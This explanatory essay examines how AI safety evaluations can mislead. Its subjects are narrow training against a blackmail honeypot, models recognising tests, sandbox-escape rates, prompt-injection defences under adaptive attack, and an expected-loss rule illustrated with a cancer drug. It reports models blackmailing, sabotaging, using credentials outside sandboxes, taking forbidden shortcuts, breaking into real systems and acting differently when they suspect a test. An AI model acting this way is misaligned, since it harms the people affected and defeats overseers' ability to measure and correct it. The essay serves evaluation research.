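Training on scenarios similar to the test did not improve results as much in held-out automated auditing, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on difficult-advice conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, matched the best honeypot result with 1/28 of the data. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment. The honeypot scores alone would not have revealed this difference between the two methods.

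Kutasov and colleagues had expected the less similar data to generalise better. If a model learns from conversations about other people's dilemmas and then behaves well when it faces one itself, it has probably learned something broader than how to respond to one kind of scenario. For the same reason, a smaller effect can be more encouraging than a very large one. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell only 3.4-fold, from 65% to 19%, but the training data looked nothing like the blackmail test.

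Kutasov and colleagues call narrow training risky because it weakens their ability to detect misalignment without making misalignment much rarer in general. For example, suppose a developer runs 20 independent honeypot scenarios on a model. If the model takes the harmful action 22% of the time, the developer has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If narrow training cuts that rate to 1%, the chance falls to 18%. If the model still misbehaves as often as before in other situations, the training has mostly made its misalignment harder to detect.

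Anthropic used this kind of training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic didn't train on those scenarios. The later models had other changes too, so the comparison can't show how much the choice of training data mattered, but it is a clear example of how a model can score almost perfectly on a test and still misbehave in other situations.

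Training directly on a test is reasonable when the test covers the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a model vulnerable to one specific jailbreak. But they regard the blackmail scenario as a sample from a much larger class of failures, so a model that has learned only to avoid blackmail is still likely to fail elsewhere. Even small details can matter. In a test involving cancer research, Sonnet 4 committed sabotage much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

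A held-out evaluation can also lose its value. If researchers try many datasets and keep the one with the best held-out score, they are selecting for that evaluation, even though they never train on it. Publishing the evaluation can weaken it too. The models in these experiments finished their initial training before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so that training couldn't have included the description. Later models could have been trained on it and might recognise the scenario.

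### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The company was simulated, with another model playing the human user and making up the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. But a model might have behaved well only because it recognised the simulation, so they also measured evaluation awareness in two ways.

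The researchers measured unprompted awareness by counting how often a model mentioned, in its answers or written reasoning, that it might be in a test. An AI scanned the transcripts for such remarks, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The researchers measured prompted awareness by asking the model either which of two transcripts was more likely to come from a test or, at the end of an interaction, whether that interaction had been a test.

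The results for two of the models show why one measure isn't enough.

| Share of cases in which the model mentioned a possible test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without written reasoning | 26.5% | 12.7% |
| With written reasoning | 36.3% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked the models to tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better, by two or three percentage points in some settings. A model that rarely mentions tests may therefore still be able to recognise them. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

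Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also overstate how much awareness affects its behavior. Souly and colleagues counted even hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in their wording, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

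The way researchers run a test can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the UK study, the model that ran the simulation could go back to an earlier point and try again, and often did so after the tested model refused or voiced suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would leave out many of the versions in which the tested model voiced suspicion, so the researchers reported separate figures for the final version, any version and the average.

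They then tried to find out how the models recognized the tests. The cause could be the environment, such as an unconvincing user or fake-looking files, or the task itself. They collected records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran the same tasks through their simulation. The models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, and often gave as their reason that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

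Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may do less damage to a test, because a model that would be equally suspicious of a real high-stakes task should behave the same way there. This is fair, but it assumes that the test uses the same mix of tasks as real use. It also doesn't cover a model that commits sabotage only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, which the researchers list among the things their tests could miss.

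Evaluation awareness appears in models from more than one company. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes how Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a very large improvement on one safety test. The test used deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, almost thirteen times less often than Mythos 5, which was released in June and did so in 39% (Help Net Security, November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2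 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a test of this kind that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a faulty sandbox and places something useful outside it, such as a password that would help the agent finish. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some prompts add urgency, but none gives the agent permission to leave the sandbox.

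Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, presented the improvement as a lower tendency to escape. In the Siren results, the improvement was specifically in misaligned use, meaning that the agent used something from outside the sandbox without a reasonable claim to permission. The rate fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

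A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would be needed to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose Mythos 5.2 has exactly the same tendencies as Mythos 5, except that it behaves perfectly whenever it acts on a suspicion that it is in a test. If w is the share of scenarios in which it does so, then

39% × (1 − w) = 3.1%

w ≈ 92%

The required share would be even higher if Mythos 5 was already holding back because it suspected a test. It may have been, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

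Published measurements of awareness in Mythos 5.2 fall on both sides of 92%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's audit, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. If w were 43%, the rate in the sandbox test would have fallen only to about 22%. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model had acted on that thought every time, the rate would have fallen more than enough, to about 1.6%.

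Neither measurement comes from the sandbox test, and considering a possibility is much weaker than acting on it. But suspicion may be most common in the scenarios that would otherwise have tempted the model, in which case a modest amount of it could prevent most of the misuse.

### Better conduct or test recognition

Comparing several models helps more than comparing only Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Readers can compare the audit figures that cheema quotes with the results from Siren.

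| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Misaligned use in Siren |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same level of awareness, but their rates of misaligned use differed by a factor of at least eight. The amount of awareness in the audit cannot explain that gap. This is the best available evidence that the newer models really behave better in weakened sandboxes, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had measured awareness and misuse in the same scenarios.

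The frequent attempts to reach outside are also some evidence of better conduct. If the model were behaving well only to satisfy an examiner, we might expect it to stay inside the sandbox. But it might also think that looking around is harmless and that the examiner cares only about whether it takes a password.

A more direct approach is to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. peralice took a honeypot that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut and added one line at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

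| Share of attempts with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when it had been told about the test, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed. Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0% of the time in most of the other honeypots in peralice's collection, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which peralice had included for comparison. We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned to recognise honeypots. However, the experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. There was only one ordinary programming task, and peralice had raised its target score to make it harder to reach honestly.

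If awareness had the same effect in Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2's rate without it would be about 15% instead of 3.1%. Mythos 5's rate of 39% would still be 2.6 times as high. There is no particular reason to expect the same size of effect in a different test, but the calculation shows that awareness could account for a large part of a thirteenfold improvement and still leave a worthwhile change in conduct.

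Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, ran a similar experiment and got a different result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose made a substantial one. They did better when the stated purpose was correct and worse when it was wrong. For instance, a model that believes a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

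If a model already assumes it is in a test, telling it so will not change its behaviour, even if that behaviour depends completely on awareness of being tested. The lack of an effect is therefore hard to interpret. Removing the suspicion is more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one way to attempt this, by inhibiting the internal activity that represents being in a test. If harmful behaviour then becomes more common, suspicion was probably suppressing it. The experiment also needs a control, such as disturbing some unrelated activity to the same degree.

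cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The complaint about direction is important, because awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believes nothing around it is real may be less careful, while one that believes someone is grading its honesty may be more careful.

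Hsu and Arnesen also compared behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, by looking for real decisions that involved a comparable choice. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, so Mythos 5.2's suspicion is not enough reason to think its 3.1% is too low. However, this kind of comparison requires similar situations in real use, which are difficult to find for rare and serious harms.

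When Anthropic's researchers described the sandbox and its rules to agents, and told them to stop and report if they lacked access, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, they fell to about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The instructions may have made the agents more willing to respect a boundary, or they may have made it obvious what the test was measuring, and it is hard to tell which. The distinction matters less for this intervention, because a company can give its agents the same instructions in real use.

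It matters more for the improvement between models, which Anthropic hasn't fully explained. Its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have contributed. If the training scenarios closely resembled Siren, the newer models may have learned to behave well in weakened sandboxes without becoming more careful elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 did with blackmail. peralice's results for Opus 5.5 make this a reasonable concern. The model rarely misused anything outside Anthropic's sandboxes, but it took forbidden shortcuts in about 30% of attempts across peralice's honeypots, three times as often as Fable 5.2.

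## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

People who attack AI models look for ways round the models' defences. Some use jailbreaks, while others use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. Developers usually run a static test, which tries a fixed list of known attacks with and without the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how earlier attempts turned out and adjusts to the defence.

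### Average and worst case

Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the defended model. A static test with n attacks estimates an average, whereas a claim of security concerns the strongest attack:

static rate = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n

worst case = the largest s(a) among all the attacks that an attacker could find

Suppose a defence always stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list and never stops the other one. The static rate is 1%, but an attacker who knows which attack works will succeed every time. If that attack were missing from the list, the static rate would be zero, but the worst-case rate would still be 100%.

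Repeated attempts can have the same effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). They took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got credit for a request if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the second had only one answer per request.

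Repeated attack attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets probably fail within a few attempts while others withstand many, so the success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

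Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Developers typically test defences with lists of old attacks, or run general-purpose attack software with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held an online contest with more than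 500 participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model treats it as data, not instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Their failure rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The failure rate of MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens what the model reads, did better but still failed 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about its design and 95% when the attacker knew it fully. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

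These rates show that the defences can be beaten, but they don't measure the effort required, which Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside. They also warn against ranking the defences by their results, because the tests differed.

An adaptive test can also overstate how often attacks succeed. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who tries 100 times on each target and counts any answer marked harmful will seem to succeed on 87% of targets, even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes some of the reported gains from one repeated-attempt method to errors by judges. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain their result.

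Using a stronger attacker does not expose every fault in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail tested against the same attack each time. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending on what text the testers let it read.

### Smaller gaps in 2026

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found smaller gaps between static and adaptive tests. They tried to get two small models to produce 300 kinds of harmful answer, first with one fixed prompt for each kind and then with an attacker allowed ten attempts. The self-reminder in the table adds a safety note to the prompt. The layered defence combines that note with spotlighting and has the model check its own answer.

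| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that static tests on Qwen show roughly three times more protection than the defences provide. That comparison uses only the defended rates, but the undefended model also became easier to beat. Measured against the undefended model, the layered defence's reduction shrank from 3.5-fold in the static test to 1.7-fold in the adaptive one on Qwen, and from 5.4-fold to 4.1-fold on Llama. The self-reminder's reduction on Llama did not shrink, at 2.7-fold in the static test and 2.9-fold in the adaptive one. Spotlighting's reduction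 on Llama halved, from 3.1-fold to 1.5-fold, although the static test had shown no significant difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder.

Most of the rise in failures on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from what the attacker learned from the model's replies. In a sample of 100 targets, the layered defence failed on 11 in the static test, on 41 when the attacker had ten attempts but never saw the replies, and on 48 in the adaptive test. A more patient attacker would probably have done better. The defence also made the models wrongly refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

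He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the model Qwen3-4B, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%, a gap of about 20 points. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points. However, the static test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

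It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended model on the same cases. The next table does this for Qwen3-4B, using averages over five static and six adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Static rate | Adaptive rate | Reduction, static | Reduction, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | – | – |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 10-fold | none |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 8.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
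| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 9.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11-fold | 11-fold |

PIGuard's tenfold effect disappeared, while RETA's elevenfold effect survived. A reader could not have told from the static results which of the two to trust. RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, uses varied attacks from a simulated attacker to train an agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. An attacker would choose the best method available, so the more relevant figure is RETA's worst result on this model, 7.5%, or three of the 40 cases.

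### What a failed attack is worth

One genuine success refutes the claim that no attack works, although it doesn't refute the weaker claim that successful attacks are rare or expensive. A failed attack supports a defence only as far as the attacker was capable of beating a weak one. Suppose a defence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that no attacker can beat a strong one. If c is the probability that this attacker would beat a weak defence, then after the attack fails

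P(strong) = 0.5/[0.5 + 0.5(1 − c)] = 1/(2 − c)

The probability that the defence is strong rises from 50% to 91% with a capable attacker (c = 0.9), but only to 56% with a poor one (c = 0.2).

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program outside the model that checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. Prompt injection succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they designed specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They warn that the lower rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because they used one handwritten template on one small model, and the template's wording may have made the agent less likely to obey.

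In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DataFilter, a defence that removes suspicious text before an agent reads it. A fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time, and the best of four existing adaptive methods succeeded 5.7% of the time. With the same number of attempts, Ma and colleagues' own search reached 33.4%. A tester who had tried only the earlier attacks might have concluded that adapting didn't help.

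Progent cut that search's success rate nearly sevenfold, from 52.4% against the undefended model to 7.7%. Although this rate is higher than the 2.6% figure, it is better evidence for Progent because the same search had beaten other defences.

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker and the model as well as the defence. Ma and colleagues' search beat PIGuard 28.0% of the time on one model and 4.6% on another, whereas Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could see the filter's confidence scores, reached 71%. Developers' own adaptive tests can also be too weak. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems, all of which had already undergone adaptive tests.

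The length of a test also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. After 25 rounds of ten attacks each, the defences had leaked only partially. In longer runs, every individual defence that relied on instructions to the model failed, the last of them in round 277. The leaks didn't get steadily worse beforehand, so early results gave little warning that a defence would fail.

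An output filter that blocks any answer containing text from the model's confidential instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that would put the leak rate below 0.02% if the scoring program caught every leak. But the scoring program looked for exact matches, as the filter did, so it could hardly have recorded a leak that the filter let through. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The attacker used the scores to decide what to try next, so it could not learn that such a leak had worked.

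### What static tests still measure

Many people who misuse a model may only copy an attack they found online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", even though determined attackers get past them. The average success rate across a list of attacks is the right measure of protection against this kind of misuse, provided the list resembles what people actually try. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that an attack success rate describes a particular population of attacks, just as a survival rate describes a particular population of patients.

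Attacks change, and old lists of them can become too easy to resist. The fixed attack in Ma and colleagues' study succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so its success rate would have been close to zero even with a useless defence. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two well-known lists for the same reason, after finding success rates of 0.7% and 2.2% without a defence.

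Public contests are one way to keep the attacks current. In the contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, but contestants succeeded against every model. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of weaknesses to find. They knew more about the agents than most real attackers would, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

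A sophisticated attack can also become common if it works widely. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. In Bayoumi and colleagues' study, by contrast, only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model worked when replayed once on Llama with the same defence.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, but 8.19% against the update that followed.

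### Guarantees by design

Cryptographers define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, so a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing can do. Narisetty and colleagues argue that training and filtering can't give such a guarantee against prompt injection, because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers solved it by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's data, instead of trying to recognise malicious entries.

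Some defences for AI agents follow the same principle. CaMeL, for example, tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what an agent may do with data from untrusted sources. Ma and colleagues point out that rewording an attack can't defeat such a system if its rules are correct. Removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards works the same way.

With a guarantee of this kind, developers no longer have to sample every possible wording, but they do have to verify that the rules are right, that the system labels data correctly and that it checks every action. These assumptions can fail. A user might paste in text from an untrusted source, which the system would then treat as trusted. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways information can leak despite its controls. Progent's permissions come partly from a language model, which an attacker might be able to mislead.

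The guarantee also covers only what the rules describe. Deep and colleagues' filter is guaranteed to block exact copies of a secret, but not reworded ones. This guarantee follows from the filter's code and doesn't depend on testing it with 15,000 attacks. Similarly, a system that controls an agent's actions doesn't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

Some tasks are hard to protect this way because the agent has to act on an untrusted message, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar. Restrictions can also prevent legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no injections of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded against it in those tests. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also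 reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models.

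## Choosing which checks a large effect still needs

Every check takes time and money, and while it runs, people may go without a safeguard that works. Anyone who finds a very large effect therefore has to decide which further checks are worth making and what to do in the meantime.

### An expected-loss rule

Let p be the chance that the effect is an artefact, H the harm of relying on the intervention if it is one, C the cost of a check and D the harm of delay. The check is worth running first when

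p × H > C + D

Suppose a company's AI agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year, and human reviewers stop 95% of them, leaving 50 incidents. New training then appears to cut the attempts twentyfold, to 50 a year. The company could keep the reviewers and have hardly any incidents, or dismiss the reviewers and have about as many incidents as before.

| Incidents a year | Reviewers kept | Reviewers dismissed |
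| --- | --- | --- |
| The training works | 2.5 | 50 |
| The training does nothing | 50 | 1,000 |

Suppose each incident costs $10,000, the reviewers cost $50,000 a month, and the effect has a 10% chance of being an artefact. A check would cost $100,000 and take a month. If the company dismisses the reviewers and takes a year to notice that the training does nothing, it will have 950 extra incidents, costing $9.5 million. Subtracting the $600,000 saved on pay gives a net loss, H, of $8.9 million, so the expected loss, p × H, is $890,000. The check and another month of pay would cost only $150,000, so the company should run the check before it dismisses anyone.

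If the company keeps the reviewers, H is close to zero, because useless training would leave it with the same 50 incidents as before. If the training works, waiting would allow about four avoidable incidents a month. So the company should release the retrained model at once and run the check while the reviewers are still there, unless it suspects that the training made the model worse in a way the test missed.

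Most of the danger in this example comes from false assurance. The useless training does no harm until the company relies on it and drops a safeguard that worked. A very large effect makes that more likely, since the company would not have dismissed the reviewers over a twofold reduction.

Nobody knows p precisely, but the check is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of an artefact above about 1 in 60, or 1.7% ($150,000 divided by $8.9 million). In the earlier illustration of Twyman's law, the chance that a tenfold effect came from a fault was 80%.

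This rule applies when the check would catch any artefact. If it would catch only a share s of them, the left side becomes p × s × H. For example, s is near zero when more scenarios are run through a faulty grader, so that check isn't worth doing even if it takes little effort.

Cheap checks should come first because they change p, the probability that the effect is an artefact. If the effect survives a check that catches nine artefacts in ten, p falls from 10% to 1.1%, which is below the break-even point, and the company can skip the expensive check. Reading the model's answers for an afternoon will lower p somewhat less, since it can expose broken outputs but not a confounder.

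### Imatinib and dostarlimab

Imatinib's early results in leukaemia were near-perfect, but researchers still had good reason to randomise patients between it and the standard combination of interferon-alpha and cytarabine. The drug could have normalised blood counts without extending life, and patients who took it gave up an established treatment. Imatinib did turn out to be as good as it looked, and Powell and colleagues credit it with narrowing the gap in life expectancy between these patients and everyone else.

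The choice was harder for dostarlimab, a drug that blocks PD-1, a protein some tumours use to escape the immune system. It works best on tumours that can't repair errors in their DNA. About 3% of locally advanced rectal cancers are of this type. In 2022, all of the first 12 patients to complete treatment at one New York hospital had a complete response, meaning examinations and scans found no remaining cancer. None needed chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery.

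With no failures in 12 patients, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 22%. In a briefing for its outside advisers, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2023), noted that only four of the 12 had been observed for a year or more, and that other hospitals might not match the result. It also cited earlier results for patients who avoided surgery after chemotherapy and radiotherapy had cleared their tumours. In one of the first published series, all the patients were alive five years later, but in a later series of 880, five-year survival was 85%.

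The FDA generally requires randomised trials when the existing treatment can cure the disease. The drug's maker, GSK, replied that such a trial was infeasible because the cancer is rare and few patients would join a trial that might assign them to surgery after seeing a 100% response rate.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Tumours don't typically shrink on their own, as the FDA acknowledged, so doctors can tell without a control group that the drug makes them disappear. It is harder to tell whether patients live as long without surgery. After standard treatment, the cancer returns locally in 5–10% of patients and elsewhere in the body in 20–30%, and most patients survive for years. These outcomes are good and vary between studies, so a single group of patients is hard to compare with them.

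Under the rule, surgery plays the same role as the company's reviewers. Dostarlimab is appealing largely because it can spare patients an operation that often damages bowel and sexual function, so delay harms patients. But if the drug only makes the cancer undetectable for a while, some patients who skip surgery will lose their best chance of a cure.

Powell and colleagues proposed a trial that would delay the comparison with surgery until relapse rates justified it. Researchers would first randomise patients between dostarlimab and two similar drugs, nivolumab and pembrolizumab, which would also show whether the effect belongs to one drug or the whole class. If relapses on one drug passed a limit fixed in advance, such as 5%, 10% or 15%, that part of the trial would close. If relapses passed the limit on all three drugs, researchers would randomise new patients between the best of them and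 standard treatment.

The design usefully commits everyone to a decision before the results arrive. How well it works depends on the numbers, which the proposal leaves open. Suppose researchers apply a 10% limit after 30 patients have taken each drug. A drug with a true relapse rate of 20% would exceed the limit 88% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would exceed it only 6% of the time. But the comparison with surgery starts only when all three drugs exceed the limit. If all three had a true rate of 20%, the comparison would start at this point about two thirds of the time.

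GSK instead ran AZUR-1, a trial at many hospitals in which all 154 patients received dostarlimab. CURE's *FDA Approves Jemperli for dMMR Locally Advanced Rectal Cancer* (2026) gives the results of AZUR-1 and of the New York trial, which had grown to 50 patients.

| Patients | Outcome | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 12 in New York | Complete response after treatment | 100% |
| 50 in New York | Complete response lasting 12 months | 93% |
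| AZUR-1, 144 assessed by the trial's own doctors | Complete response lasting 12 months | 68% |
| AZUR-1, 116 assessed by independent reviewers | Complete response lasting 12 months | 47% |

The fall from 100% to 47% makes the later result look worse than it was, because another 33% of the patients whom the independent reviewers assessed had a complete response but less than 12 months of observation. Some successes also looked like failures on scans. Fifteen patients had surgery after dostarlimab alone because imaging suggested that cancer remained, but surgeons found none in 12 of them. Even so, an effect that looked perfect in 12 patients now looks very good but not perfect, and 39 of the 154 patients (25%) went on to surgery or further treatment.

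The definition of failure determines whether Powell and colleagues' limit would have triggered a comparison with surgery. A limit on relapses would not have been reached, because after a median of 26 months the cancer had not progressed in any patient with a complete or near-complete response. But a limit on the share of patients who need other treatment would have been exceeded even if it were set at 15%.

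On 19 October 2026, the FDA granted dostarlimab accelerated approval, which lets doctors use a drug based on early signs of benefit while the company collects more evidence (FDA, 2026). GSK must keep following patients to show that the benefit lasts, according to *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Dostarlimab for dMMR Rectal Cancer* (Grossi, 2026). Among 27 New York patients with at least three years of follow-up, one had a recurrence. That is encouraging, but with so few patients the true recurrence rate could still be about 16%.

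Doctors in AZUR-1 kept examining the patients who skipped surgery, every four months for two years and then every six months, and could still operate if the tumour came back. This close monitoring reduces H and makes approval without a randomised trial easier to defend.

### How large an effect regulators require

Several researchers behind the tenfold rule later studied what regulators do. Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues (2019), in *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices*, examined 677 applications from two FDA programmes, one for promising drugs and one for devices that treat rare conditions. The agency had approved 68 of them without a randomised trial. It wanted randomised trials afterwards for 17 of those, all drugs.

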